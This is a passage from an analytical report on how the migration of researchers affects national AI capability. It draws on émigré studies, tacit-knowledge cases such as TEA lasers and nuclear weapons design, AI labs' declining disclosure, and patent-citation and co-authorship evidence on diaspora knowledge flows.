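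Young mathematicians lost most. Among those who had been publishing for less than ten years, perfect overlap with Soviet research tripled the rate at which people stopped publishing. Others moved to weaker universities. Americans who wrote papers with an émigré were spared, as they produced about as many highly cited papers as before. (They may also have been the ones best placed to cope.)

The losses to individual mathematicians are clearer than any gain to American mathematics as a whole. Borjas and Doran estimated how many papers a year established American mathematicians would have published without the influx, and compared this with actual output.

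| Period | Predicted without the influx | Published by established Americans | Published by émigrés in the US | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | 9,482 | 8,875 | 371 | 9,246 |
| 1992–2008 | 7,548 | 7,399 | 432 | 7,831 |

In the first row, Americans lost about 1.6 papers for every paper an émigré published. In the second, they lost about 0.3, and the margin of error includes no loss. Neither total differs significantly from its prediction.

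The two rows use different methods and cover different periods. The first estimate projects careers forward from data that end in 1991, so it counts the effects of anything else that depressed American mathematics in the 1990s as displacement by the émigrés. The second compares exposed with unexposed mathematicians, so it leaves out any harm that affected both groups equally. The true displacement probably lies somewhere in the wide range between the two estimates.

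American mathematicians would have faced some of this competition even without the émigrés, because mathematicians who stayed in Moscow could now submit papers to Western journals too. Borjas and Doran compared countries and found larger losses where more émigrés had settled. Their estimate for the ten largest mathematical communities implies that arrivals caused about 70% of the American loss. The figure falls to about 11% when they use 26 countries, including small ones such as Israel and Sweden that received very many émigrés for their size. The study is therefore much better evidence that competition hurt some Americans than that keeping the émigrés out would have protected them.

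Evidence from other fields is mixed. Bernstein and colleagues list four studies in which an increase in immigrant inventors did not reduce invention by natives. They also list a study of visa lotteries in which winning firms were no more innovative than losing ones.

### Why chemistry and mathematics differ

In both émigré studies, established researchers gained little or nothing on average, but the studies differ on whether there was room for more people.

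American mathematics had very little room for Soviet émigrés. Between 1990 and 1994, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in PhD-granting mathematics departments grew only from 6,008 to 6,147, and it fell at the better-ranked departments. Federal money for mathematics research declined slightly over the decade. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations to help pay for Soviet mathematicians, and all of them refused. Because jobs and journal pages were limited, an émigré who got a post or published a paper often did so in place of someone else.

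Chemical companies could hire anyone who had a profitable idea, and the patent office does not limit how many patents it grants each year. People drawn to the émigrés' fields could therefore find work in them, even though the émigrés arrived during the Depression.

The studies also cover different people. Moser and colleagues include every American inventor, whenever they started. Borjas and Doran's totals cover only émigrés and mathematicians who had published before 1990, so they exclude new entrants like those behind the growth in chemistry. A separate estimate for doctoral students suggests that including new entrants wouldn't have changed the result much. The gains to the 3% of students with a Soviet supervisor were smaller than the losses to students whose American supervisors faced Soviet competition.

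### Which case frontier AI resembles

AI companies have growing budgets, so they can create research jobs in a way that mathematics departments could not. The number of papers that can be published isn't fixed either, as the growth of NeurIPS shows. Researchers at a frontier laboratory compete for compute instead.

If a laboratory hires 10% more researchers of average ability without buying more chips, each researcher has 9% less compute for experiments. Under Tadepalli's formula, research progress rises by 5.4%. Each newcomer adds a little over half of what an average researcher produces, because colleagues' lost output offsets the other 45%. This loss is far smaller than the short-run loss in mathematics and fairly close to the long-run one. If the laboratory's compute also grows by 10%, colleagues lose no output.

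Total compute is growing fast, but compute per researcher is harder to know because companies disclose little about how they divide their compute. A country short of chips could end up like American mathematics in 1992, with more talented people than it can put to work.

Displacing local researchers can still increase national capability. If a laboratory can run only 100 experiments this month and a newcomer has a better idea than the hundredth on the list, a local researcher loses a slot but the laboratory gains. There is a hint of this even in mathematics, where papers by the established Americans and the émigrés together drew 3.7% more citations than Borjas and Doran predicted without the influx, though the difference is well within the margin of error. Frontier AI probably depends more on its best ideas than on the number of papers, so replacing weaker work with stronger work should matter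 more there.

University AI departments look much more like the mathematics case, with limited posts and little compute. They produce hardly any notable models on their own, so crowding out there would do little direct damage to frontier capability. It could still do harm later, because universities train the people who will enter the field, and in chemistry new entrants supplied nearly all the gain.

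On balance, frontier companies resemble the chemists' case more than the mathematicians', for as long as their compute keeps pace with their hiring.

### Immigrant founders and staff

Ilya Sutskever, who was born in the Soviet Union and grew up in Israel and Canada, co-founded OpenAI. Half the researchers on a leaked list from Meta's superintelligence laboratory were from China. These facts show that immigrants hold important positions in American AI, but not how much weaker American AI would be without them.

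Counting companies with at least one immigrant founder also overstates immigrants' role in founding them. Kermani and McQuade report that 33% of American startups founded between 2000 and 2017, across all industries, had an immigrant founder. But 22% had both immigrant and US-born founders, leaving 11% with only immigrant founders. If one in six founders were an immigrant and every company had three founders grouped at random, 42% of companies would have at least one immigrant founder.

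The same research does offer evidence that combining immigrant and US-born founders itself helps startups grow. Three years after founding, startups with both had 23% more employees than those with only US-born founders. Strong founders may seek each other out, so the researchers also used chance variation in the share of foreign students on a given university course from year to year, which affects a native student's odds of meeting a future immigrant co-founder. The estimate based on that variation is larger, at 44%. Nobody has repeated this analysis for AI companies alone, which are few and depend heavily on money for compute.

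Suppose the United States had refused a founder a visa. Someone else might have started a similar company there, the founder might have started it in another country, or nobody might have started it. A count of immigrant founders can't distinguish between these cases. The United States would lose little capability in the first case, and a larger, roughly equal amount in each of the other two. The gap between countries would shrink most in the second case, because a rival would gain what the United States lost.

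Staff may also be hard to replace. Bernstein and colleagues found that when an immigrant inventor died, surviving collaborators made up only about a fifth of the loss by working with other people. Replacement would probably be easier when an employer knows years ahead that a visa won't come, because the employer has more time to find someone.

If every foreign-educated author in Carnegie's sample left the United States and all the compute stayed, the country would have 65% fewer top-tier researchers and, by a rough estimate from Tadepalli's formula, about 44% less research progress. Hiring Americans in their place would reduce that loss. The loss would be larger if the people who left were better than average, or if those who remained had been learning from them.

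## Know-how that moves only with people

When a researcher emigrates, the colleagues left behind may already know most of what the emigrant knew, and a rival company may learn it just by reading. *Codified knowledge*, which is set down in papers, code, patents or released models, can cross a border without a person. Tacit knowledge spreads only through contact with people who have it. The more of frontier AI's valuable knowledge is tacit, the more migration determines which countries have it.

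### Polanyi's idea and the TEA laser

Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in mid-twentieth-century Britain, developed the idea of tacit knowledge, which he summarized as "we can know more than we can tell." Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, but nobody learns how from a textbook. His reasons for developing the idea were partly political. According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Polanyi feared that governments would take control of science, as Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union had. If some scientific knowledge was too personal for a state to possess, governments would have to leave science to the scientists.

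The idea is hard to test, because people can't list what they can't put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins avoided this problem by choosing a device that either works or doesn't, and asking each laboratory how it had learned to build one. His study, *The TEA Set* (1974), followed the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in early 1968, but the design stayed secret until 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

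By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built a TEA laser or were trying to. About 13 new papers a quarter cited the original article. Yet Collins found nobody who had succeeded from written sources alone, even with access to internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from people who "had all the particulars" but no working laser, and both failed.

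Some of the trouble was deliberate. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

But the people who had built working lasers often didn't know which details mattered. One laser depended on the inductance of a transformer, which people then thought insignificant, and only a scientist with previous experience noticed this. Treating an unimportant detail as critical was just as harmful. One British laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, and couldn't. Another had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought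 the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

Collins picked a new, experimental field because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there, so the study doesn't show how common the problem is in science generally. It is also weaker evidence for the importance of migration than people sometimes assume. Only four of the 12 transfers of laser-building knowledge that Collins mapped between laboratories involved anyone moving, and some of those moves were just for a fellowship or a student placement. Visits and telephone calls were enough for the other eight.

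### Bombs from blueprints

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because governments have tried to stop their designers from moving between countries. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the knowledge of how to make these weapons could be partly lost. If designers retired without training successors, the drawings and reports would survive, but anyone starting again would have to reinvent much of the craft.

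MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* begins a version of the argument with the first atomic bomb. By April 1943 the physicists at Los Alamos already had the basic idea. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had thought that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems of designing the bomb, and the laboratory's first plan was for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the extra work was practical, such as moulding explosives without cracks or bubbles and setting them off at every point at once.

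MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s the designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but they still thought a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25% of it. They used their own judgement to decide which parts of a simulation to trust. New designers needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to master the work, and by one estimate the country had about fifty good designers. One designer tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook and couldn't.

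The designers had a motive for stressing their own judgement, since some were fighting a proposed ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore looked at what happened when people without that experience tried to build bombs. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project had taken. In the United States, a second weapons laboratory opened at Livermore in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents. Its first two tests failed, and one explosion was too weak to destroy the tower holding the bomb.

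Other factors complicate both cases. The Soviet Union had to create an entire atomic industry in those four years, so missing know-how explains only part of the delay. Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos and was trying out a new bomb material. Later national programmes also count against the theory, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. The first test in each seems to have worked, usually without much personal contact with an earlier programme.

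### Rebuilding know-how and writing it down

Dennis draws a more modest conclusion from the same history. A country without tacit knowledge will probably still build a bomb, but it will fail more often at first, spend more and take longer. Unlike the pioneers, it also has the advantage of knowing that a bomb can be built.

To test how far newcomers could get by reading, America's Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists unfamiliar with nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. However, a design on paper leaves out manufacturing, which had given the Soviet team the most trouble.

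Tacit knowledge can also stop being tacit. When biologists first used PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Later, manufacturers built the skill into machines that any laboratory could buy. The same thing began to happen with TEA lasers while Collins was studying them. Two Canadian firms acquired rights to make them, and one article provided scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. (An American group that decided to build from this article still began by telephoning its authors, and then changed the electrodes from aluminium to graphite.)

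A lack of tacit knowledge usually only delays a determined, well-funded group. The delay matters more when the field is moving faster. In frontier AI, a four-year delay would be enormous, and a company could lose its lead after a delay of even six months.

### Know-how in a frontier laboratory

Software, unlike a laser, is easy to copy perfectly. A company with enough compute and another company's code, data and training records could produce nearly the same model without understanding why it works. Know-how matters more for building the next model, for which there are no files to copy yet.

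Part of that know-how is judgement about which experiments to run. A full-size training run costs too much to repeat for every idea, so researchers try ideas on small models and guess which improvements will also work in a large one. Someone who has seen many such guesses succeed or fail at full size should guess better, but would struggle to write down how. This is probably the most tacit knowledge in the field, at least until AI systems can make these judgements themselves.

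Keeping a large training job running is another skill. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, about one every three hours. Engineers have to work out quickly whether a fault lies in a chip, the network or the software, while thousands of expensive chips sit idle. They can turn much of what they learn into monitoring and recovery software, so this skill may become routine, as PCR did.

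Researchers also know which approaches have failed, and this can save a new employer a lot of time. Suppose a laboratory has 20 equally promising ideas, only one of which works, and each takes two weeks to test. It will take 21 weeks on average to find the right one. A recruit who already knows that 15 of them fail cuts the average to six weeks. The recruit could explain this in an afternoon, so the knowledge isn't tacit in Polanyi's sense. Others lack it only because nobody has published it, and passing it on may amount to theft of trade secrets.

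One recruit may bring only part of a laboratory's know-how. In a later book, reviewed by Taber (2013), Collins argued that an important kind of tacit knowledge belongs to a community rather than to any one person. The weapons designers' judgement was partly collective in this way, since senior designers checked junior designers' work and every design went through intensive review before production. If frontier AI is similar, hiring five people who have worked together should bring more know-how than hiring five equally good people from different places.

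### What companies no longer publish

AI companies now publish much less of what a newcomer would need. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and made the code open source for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), the size of the training dataset or the length of training for several of their largest models. Industry alone produced 19 of the 100 most cited AI publications of 2022, but only six of those of 2024.

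*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. New criteria and newly added companies may explain some of the fall, and the index also covers topics that have little to do with know-how, such as usage policies. But some companies did stop disclosing some technical information. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

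Knowledge can be secret without being tacit. A training recipe in an internal document is codified, but the company doesn't let outsiders read it. The two kinds of knowledge look much the same to an outsider, because hiring someone who has the knowledge helps in either case. But a leaked document can reveal a secret recipe all at once and can't transfer a skill that takes years to learn. The decline in disclosure therefore makes people more important as carriers of knowledge, even if most of what they know could be written down.

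### What recruiters pay for

In June 2025 OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta replied that only a few senior people had received offers that large, and that the offers weren't simply signing bonuses. Even so, companies were willing to pay very large sums for individual researchers, which suggests that those researchers had something the companies couldn't get by reading.

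It is less clear what companies are paying for when they recruit AI researchers. A company that spends $10 billion a year on compute gains $100 million a year if a recruit makes its use of compute 1% more efficient. The recruit might do this with inside knowledge of another laboratory's methods, or through talent that doesn't depend on having worked there. The company may also be paying to weaken a competitor, or to hire a leader whom others will follow.

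High pay is also weak evidence of gains and losses between countries. When Meta hires from OpenAI, know-how moves from one American company to another. Even when a recruit moves to another country, the former employer keeps whatever the recruit's colleagues know, so the new employer's gain can be much larger than the old one's loss.

Changes in pay over time would be more informative than the level of pay. If companies are paying for inside knowledge, offers should drop as a researcher's experience goes out of date, and equally talented people who have never worked at a frontier laboratory should get much less. Neither should happen if companies are paying for talent. A handful of press reports about individual offers aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

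Inside knowledge probably goes out of date quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. At that rate, someone using a two-year-old recipe needs 4 to 36 times as much compute as someone using the latest one. Judgement about which experiments to run should last longer than any particular recipe, though it may also become less useful when the field changes direction.

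### Papers and models that crossed borders

China provides the best evidence that know-how can spread without migration. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but didn't explain the training in detail. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months later. R1's core contributors were all educated in China. They could have learned something from colleagues with American experience, but DeepSeek evidently didn't need to recruit the people who had built o1.

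DeepSeek then published much of what it had learned. Its paper on R1 has a section on approaches that failed, which researchers usually share by word of mouth. These include scoring each step of the model's reasoning and searching through possible answers the way game-playing programs do.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K2 model in July 2025 with a design close to DeepSeek's V3, including a technique called multi-head latent attention. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* says this technique and another of DeepSeek's design improvements cut running costs enough to start a price war among Chinese developers. Moonshot trained the model with a version of Muon, a method of adjusting a model's parameters that Keller Jordan, a researcher in the United States, had described in a 2024 blog post. The original method became unstable in very large models. Moonshot found a fix and trained Kimi K2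 on 15.5 trillion tokens (fragments of text) without any sudden jumps in error. It published the details, so knowledge about running large training jobs had travelled from the United States to China and back in writing.

Alibaba's Qwen models also carry AI capability out of China. By Stanford HAI's count, Alibaba released 11 notable models in 2025, behind only OpenAI and Google. Early that year, researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington and elsewhere turned a Qwen model into a reasoning model, s1, by training it on 1,000 examples. They didn't need to hire anyone from Alibaba because they could download the model.

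Patent citations also support this. Stanford HAI reports that American AI patent filings cite Chinese patents far more often than Chinese filings cite American ones. But China grants about three quarters of the world's AI patents, so Americans have more to cite, and citation habits differ between countries.

A downloadable model doesn't contain the know-how needed to build its successor. Anyone can run and adapt it, but its developer may keep the training data and most of the choices behind it secret. Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta an average transparency score of 30, below the average for all companies, even though all three had released their main models openly. Training data is among the subjects companies disclose least about.

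Outsiders have still learned a lot about data. Patel and Han's twelvefold gain came entirely from public text collections. Stanford HAI also reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and attributes this to careful data selection and cleaning. Public methods are no longer primitive, though frontier companies may well have better ones that they keep secret.

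DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a reason for publishing in an interview quoted in *What does the man behind DeepSeek want* (Sun, 2025). He said that any advantage from keeping AI closed "will be short-lived", so DeepSeek was "embedding value in our team", whose members accumulate know-how as they work. On this view, a company loses little by giving away its latest model, because competitors would soon have worked it out anyway and the ability to make the next one stays with its staff.

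Liang told investors in a leaked talk that the main gap with the United States was access to compute, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*. He doesn't seem to think that China's main problem is a shortage of such people. Because he was raising money, he had a reason to name a problem that money can help solve, but American controls on chip exports to China make his claim easy to believe.

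### Telling the channels apart

If the movement of people limits how fast know-how spreads, laboratories with the same papers and similar compute should get different results depending on whom they have hired. A technique should appear at a new laboratory soon after someone who knows it arrives, and often before anyone publishes it. Laboratories that have only the publication should fail at first when they try the technique, as Collins's laser builders did. If access to papers and released models is the limit instead, most laboratories should adopt a technique soon after publication, whether or not they have hired anyone who has used it.

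To check this for AI, someone would need to know when each laboratory first used a technique, when the technique was published, and the career histories of the people who knew it. They would also have to allow for compute, because a laboratory short of chips may understand a method but be unable to use it. Ideally, some of the moves would be decided by chance, so that they could compare, for example, researchers who lost a visa lottery with similar researchers who won.

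Collins's central observation comes from a small group of laser laboratories. Of the AI studies described so far, those by Carnegie and The Economist tracked researchers but not the techniques they knew, while Patel and Han measured the value of public techniques but not who brought them to a laboratory. R1 comes closer to a test, and it is evidence against the idea that China needs to hire people from American laboratories to catch up with a particular advance.

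R1 is much weaker evidence about countries that have no comparable team. Collins noticed that laboratories with relevant expertise generally needed fewer visits before their lasers worked. DeepSeek's researchers likewise had enough experience to fill the gaps in what others had published. Researchers in a country where few people have run large training jobs, as is probably the case in India, would find the same papers harder to use. A dozen experienced researchers might therefore add much more to India's capability than to China's, provided they had the compute.

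## Knowledge that flows back through collaborators and emigrant communities

A country can gain from researchers who never move back. Emigrants may write papers with former colleagues, advise them informally, and visit regularly to give talks. A few invest in companies at home or persuade an employer to open a laboratory there. The gain is hard to measure because nobody records informal advice, so economists mostly count joint publications and citations.

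### Real citations and matched controls

If a patent from Bangalore cites one by an Indian inventor in Silicon Valley, knowledge may have travelled through the Indian community. But some such citations would occur even if nobody in Bangalore had ever spoken to an emigrant, because both places have many software inventors and many of those in Silicon Valley are Indian.

Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, dealt with this problem by comparing patents that cite an invention with similar patents that don't:

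1. Take a patent and find the later patents that cite it.
2. For each citing patent, pick a control, which is a patent of about the same date in the same technical class that doesn't cite the original.
3. Count how many of the citing patents come from the original inventor's city, and how many of the controls do.

Suppose 70 of 1,000 citing patents come from the same city as the patent they cite, but only 10 of 1,000 controls do. The controls show how many matches to expect from industry clustering alone, so same-city citations are seven times as common as clustering would predict. In the actual data, according to Arora, Belenzon and Lee, citing patents were five to ten times as likely as controls to come from the same metropolitan area. The effect faded as patents aged. The same method works for other connections, such as a shared ethnic background or a city where the inventor used to live.

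The controls have to match closely, though. Thompson and Fox-Kean objected in 2005 that a broad technical class can contain quite different inventions, so a citing patent may resemble the original more closely than its control does. Because people who do closely related work often live near each other, this mismatch can make knowledge flows look more local than they are. *Localized knowledge spillovers and patent citations* (Murata, Nakajima and colleagues, 2013) used finer controls and still found that knowledge flows were local.

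Citations are also a noisy record of knowledge flows. Patent examiners add some of them, so the inventor may never have seen the cited patent. *Brain drain or brain bank?* (Agrawal, Kapur and colleagues, 2011) cites a survey of inventors in which about a quarter of the answers indicated a fairly clear spillover, a quarter a possible one, and half none. A lot of useful knowledge, such as a warning that an approach has failed, produces no citation.

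### Former colleagues and former employers

In *Gone but not forgotten*, Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2006) used citations to estimate how much knowledge flows back from inventors who have moved away. They found that about 50% more knowledge flowed to an inventor's previous location than if the inventor had never lived there. Much of the extra flow ran through links between institutions.

Companies can also learn from employees who have left. Rosenkopf and Corredoira (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, found that semiconductor companies became more likely to cite the patents of companies that had hired their former employees, especially when those companies were far away. Oettl and Agrawal (2008) suggest that the old employer may also learn from people outside the new one. Someone who leaves Siemens in Germany for IBM in Canada also meets Canadians who don't work for IBM, and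 may tell old colleagues at Siemens what those people are doing. Prato estimates that when inventors move between Europe and the United States, the collaborators they leave behind become 16% more productive.

The 50% figure doesn't show that the old location benefits from the move, because colleagues there might have learned even more if the inventor had stayed. To test whether emigration improves access to knowledge at home, researchers have to compare what people there learn from emigrants with what they learn from inventors who stayed.

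### India's emigrants and its inventors at home

Agrawal and Kapur's study makes this comparison for India. The researchers examined the earlier patents cited by 831 American patents that were applied for between 1981 and 2000 and whose inventors all lived in India. Here the controls are matched to the cited patents instead of the citing ones. The matched sample had 9,520 earlier patents, half of them cited and half controls. To identify emigrants, Agrawal and colleagues looked for inventors outside India with one of 6,885 surnames that are very likely to be Indian. In a telephone survey, 97% of people with such names said they were of Indian origin.

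If location and community made no difference, about half of the earlier patents in every group would be real citations.

| Inventors of the earlier patent | Share that were real citations | Premium over the first row | Real citations per control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside India, no Indian surname | 49.0% | – | 0.96 |
| Indian emigrants | 55.6% | 14% | 1.25 |
| Living in India | 88.5% | 81% | 7.7 |

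The last column is easier to interpret than the premiums of 14% and 81% that people usually quote. Inventors in India cited one another nearly eight times as often as the mix of technologies would predict, but cited emigrants only 1.25 times as often as predicted. Some of the citations within India are inventors and companies citing their own earlier patents, but the home advantage remains large after adjusting for this.

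Agrawal and colleagues use the two premiums to work out what happens when an inventor leaves. Call the home premium *c* and the emigrant premium *d*. For the people who remain, a nearby colleague becomes a distant one, so they lose access to knowledge if *c* is larger than *d*. The country also loses someone who was learning from everybody else. If all *N* of its inventors start at home, and leaving foreign inventors aside, one departure changes the total knowledge reaching inventors at home by an amount proportional to

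(*N* − 1) × (*d* − 1 − 2*c*)

Emigration therefore increases the total only if the emigrant premium, *d*, is greater than 1 + 2*c*. With *c* at 0.81, *d* would have to be above 262%, but the estimate is 14%.

In practice, hardly any result could pass this test. Half the sample consists of controls, so neither premium can be much more than 104%, the value it would have if every patent in a group were a real citation. Comparing *c* with *d* is more informative, and that comparison still favours inventors at home by a wide margin.

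India's most cited inventions show a different pattern. In the top 7% of patents, the emigrant premium rises to about 103%, while the home premium falls to about 52% and could be due to chance. This is the evidence for a "brain bank", in which emigrants build up knowledge abroad that people at home can draw on. It would matter a lot for frontier AI, where the best work counts for far more than the average. But the group contains only 59 Indian patents, and the emigrant premium is as high as the method allows because every emigrant patent in the comparison was a real citation rather than a control. That can easily happen when there are few emigrant patents. It also explains the very small margin of error reported for this estimate, which therefore doesn't show that the estimate is reliable.

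Computing is another exception. The home premium was only about 12% and the emigrant premium about 16%, and neither differs reliably from zero. The 105 Indian patents in the field are too few to rule out a fairly large home advantage. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that Indian computing, which was already internationally competitive, may have drawn on knowledge from around the world.

The effect of emigrants also depended on who employed them. Inventors working for multinationals in India were particularly likely to cite Indian emigrants in the same company's offices abroad. With these citations treated separately, the remaining emigrant effect is indistinguishable from zero. The inventors who left were also unusually good, since the patents they produced before emigrating averaged 18 citations, compared with about two for other patents, although there were only 22 such patents.

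### Factory output

Citations are useful to a country only if the knowledge behind them helps it produce something. Kerr (2008), in *Ethnic Scientific Communities and International Technology Diffusion*, used names on American patents to measure ethnic scientific communities in the United States. When these communities strengthened a foreign country's scientific integration with the American frontier by 10%, its manufacturing output rose by 1% to 3%. The effect was strongest in high-tech industries and in Chinese economies.

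Growth at home could lead more scientists to go abroad, which would make emigrants' contribution to that growth look larger than it is. Kerr therefore also used changes in American immigration quotas, which altered the number of arrivals for reasons that had little to do with manufacturing abroad.

Factories can grow quickly by adopting technology that is years behind the frontier. Kerr's result is therefore better evidence that emigrants help a country catch up than that they help it lead. India's AI researchers are far from the frontier, so catching up would still be a large gain. China has less to gain this way because it is already close to the frontier.

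### Home bias in citations

People may cite their compatriots because they recognise the names, read the same language and go to the same conferences, rather than because they learned from them. Researchers call this *home bias*, and it could explain part of the large home premium in India. Matched controls don't remove it, because they account only for where similar work takes place.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, looked for home bias in 39 million journal articles published between 2000 and 2022. Their model accounted for how much each city published, how much other cities tended to cite it, and how far apart the cities were. Most countries cited their own research more than these factors would predict. They also cited American research more than expected and Chinese research less. Chinese articles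 had a far stronger tendency to cite American ones than the reverse.

Citations may understate what the United States learns from China, because American researchers can read a Chinese paper without citing it. Alternatively, Americans may in fact read less Chinese work. Wu and colleagues also left out conference papers, which contain much of AI researchers' best work.

A better test is to follow the same paper as its author moves, since its content doesn't change. Ganguli (2015), in *Immigration and Ideas*, did this for Russian scientists who went to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. Americans began to cite the émigrés' Soviet-era papers more, compared with similar papers by other Soviet scientists. The increase was greatest for papers with high impact and for those that Americans had already been able to get. Having the author nearby apparently led people to use work that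 they could have read years earlier. (Some may have cited a new colleague out of politeness.)

In that case the knowledge went from the origin country to the host. Testing for a return flow would mean checking whether scientists who stayed in Russia began to cite more American research in the fields where their former colleagues now worked.

### Co-authors after a move

Joint papers are better evidence of personal contact than citations are, because co-authors have normally worked together and may have shared knowledge that neither would write down. However, researchers' collaboration with colleagues in their origin country falls quickly after they move.

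Wu and colleagues followed 8,179 researchers who had changed countries once and had published for at least five years before and after the move. They compared them with researchers who hadn't moved but had started publishing in the same year and had similar output and research topics. Before the move, the two groups collaborated in much the same way. Afterwards, the migrants' collaboration with the origin country dropped sharply and then levelled off, while their collaboration with the host country kept growing. Citation patterns changed little.

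This is especially discouraging for tacit knowledge, because the contact that could transmit it weakens. Citations continue, but they might come from reading alone.

The drop may be smaller for the emigrants who matter most to their origin countries. The sample excluded anyone who had affiliations in both countries for more than two years, and these people probably do the most to connect the two. Many people in the sample also came from rich countries, most often the United States, Britain, Germany, Canada and Italy, where former colleagues need less help from abroad.

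Distance has become a greater obstacle to joint work, despite video calls. Wu and colleagues' estimates, converted into percentages, imply that doubling the distance between two cities in different countries reduced the expected number of joint papers by about 23% in 2000 and about 28% in 2022. The reduction in citations was never more than about 1.4%.

Indian researchers who settle abroad keep some co-authors at home. Siraj, Harikrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers*, reconstructed the careers of 97,308 people who had begun publishing in India. About 28% of them moved abroad, and most of those had no recorded return. People who settled abroad had 11% to 17% of their co-authors in India. For researchers who never left, the share was about 48% at the career stage when others typically emigrated.

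By this rough comparison, emigrants have between a quarter and a third of the usual share of Indian co-authors. The true share after emigration could be lower if the average includes papers from before they left. But Siraj and colleagues point out that co-authorship doesn't capture mentoring, joint grants and informal advice. Their main results were similar in computer science and in other fields.

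### Joint AI papers by Americans and Chinese

A study by alphaXiv, a company that helps people follow AI research, found that AI researchers in the United States and China had worked together more often since 2018 than those in any other two countries (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*). Microsoft, which has long had laboratories in China, had shared credit with Chinese organisations on at least 92 important papers, and Meta on at least 28. Apple, Google, Intel and Salesforce had also published widely read papers with Chinese partners.

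Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that researchers in the two countries had almost no special preference for working with each other, and that this slight preference had weakened since 2015. The two findings are compatible, because countries with many researchers will have many joint papers even if everyone chooses partners at random. A field with 40 researchers in China, 35 in the United States and five in each of five other countries would have 1,400 possible pairs between China and the United States, but only 175 between the United States and each of the other countries.

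The alphaXiv counts therefore show a lot of contact, but not that emigrants are responsible for it. Establishing that would require knowing how many of the papers have an American-based author who came from China, and how many similar papers Americans without that background write with Chinese partners. Microsoft's own laboratories in China are an obvious alternative explanation for its count. The figure of 92 papers since 2018 is only about one a month, although it leaves out less prominent work. American investigations of scientists with Chinese ties have since made some people wary of such collaboration.

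### Investment by emigrants and their employers

Some emigrants help bring foreign companies to their countries of origin. In *Ethnic Innovation and US Multinational Firm Activity*, Foley and Kerr found that when inventors of a particular ethnicity did a larger share of an American multinational's inventing, their native countries also received a larger share of its foreign activity. These inventors also seemed to help companies open affiliates without a local partner.

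Kerr and Kerr studied patents with inventors both inside and outside the United States. Companies often produced such patents when they began research in a new region, especially one with weak protection for intellectual property. The patents were also related to the ethnic make-up of a company's American inventors and to transfers of inventors within the company.

The direction of causation is uncertain in this research, because a company that already plans to expand in India may hire Indian inventors for that purpose. Foreign laboratories also do not always spread much knowledge in their host country. A company without a local partner can keep its methods to itself, and other employers may learn little until its staff change jobs.

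Emigrants seldom invest in their home countries themselves. McKenzie and Gibson's *The Economic Consequences of "Brain Drain" of the Best and Brightest* surveyed people from five countries who had been outstanding at school or university, wherever they now lived. Most of the migrants from poorer countries sent money home, but few were involved in trade or foreign investment. The largest effect of emigration by far was on the migrants' own incomes. AI founders may be richer and better connected than the people surveyed, so the survey doesn't rule out large investments by a few of them.

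### When employers forbid publication

The people in these studies could patent or publish their work, but researchers at frontier AI companies often can't. If a company won't release a result, the researcher can't write it up with a former supervisor, and nobody in their home country can cite it.

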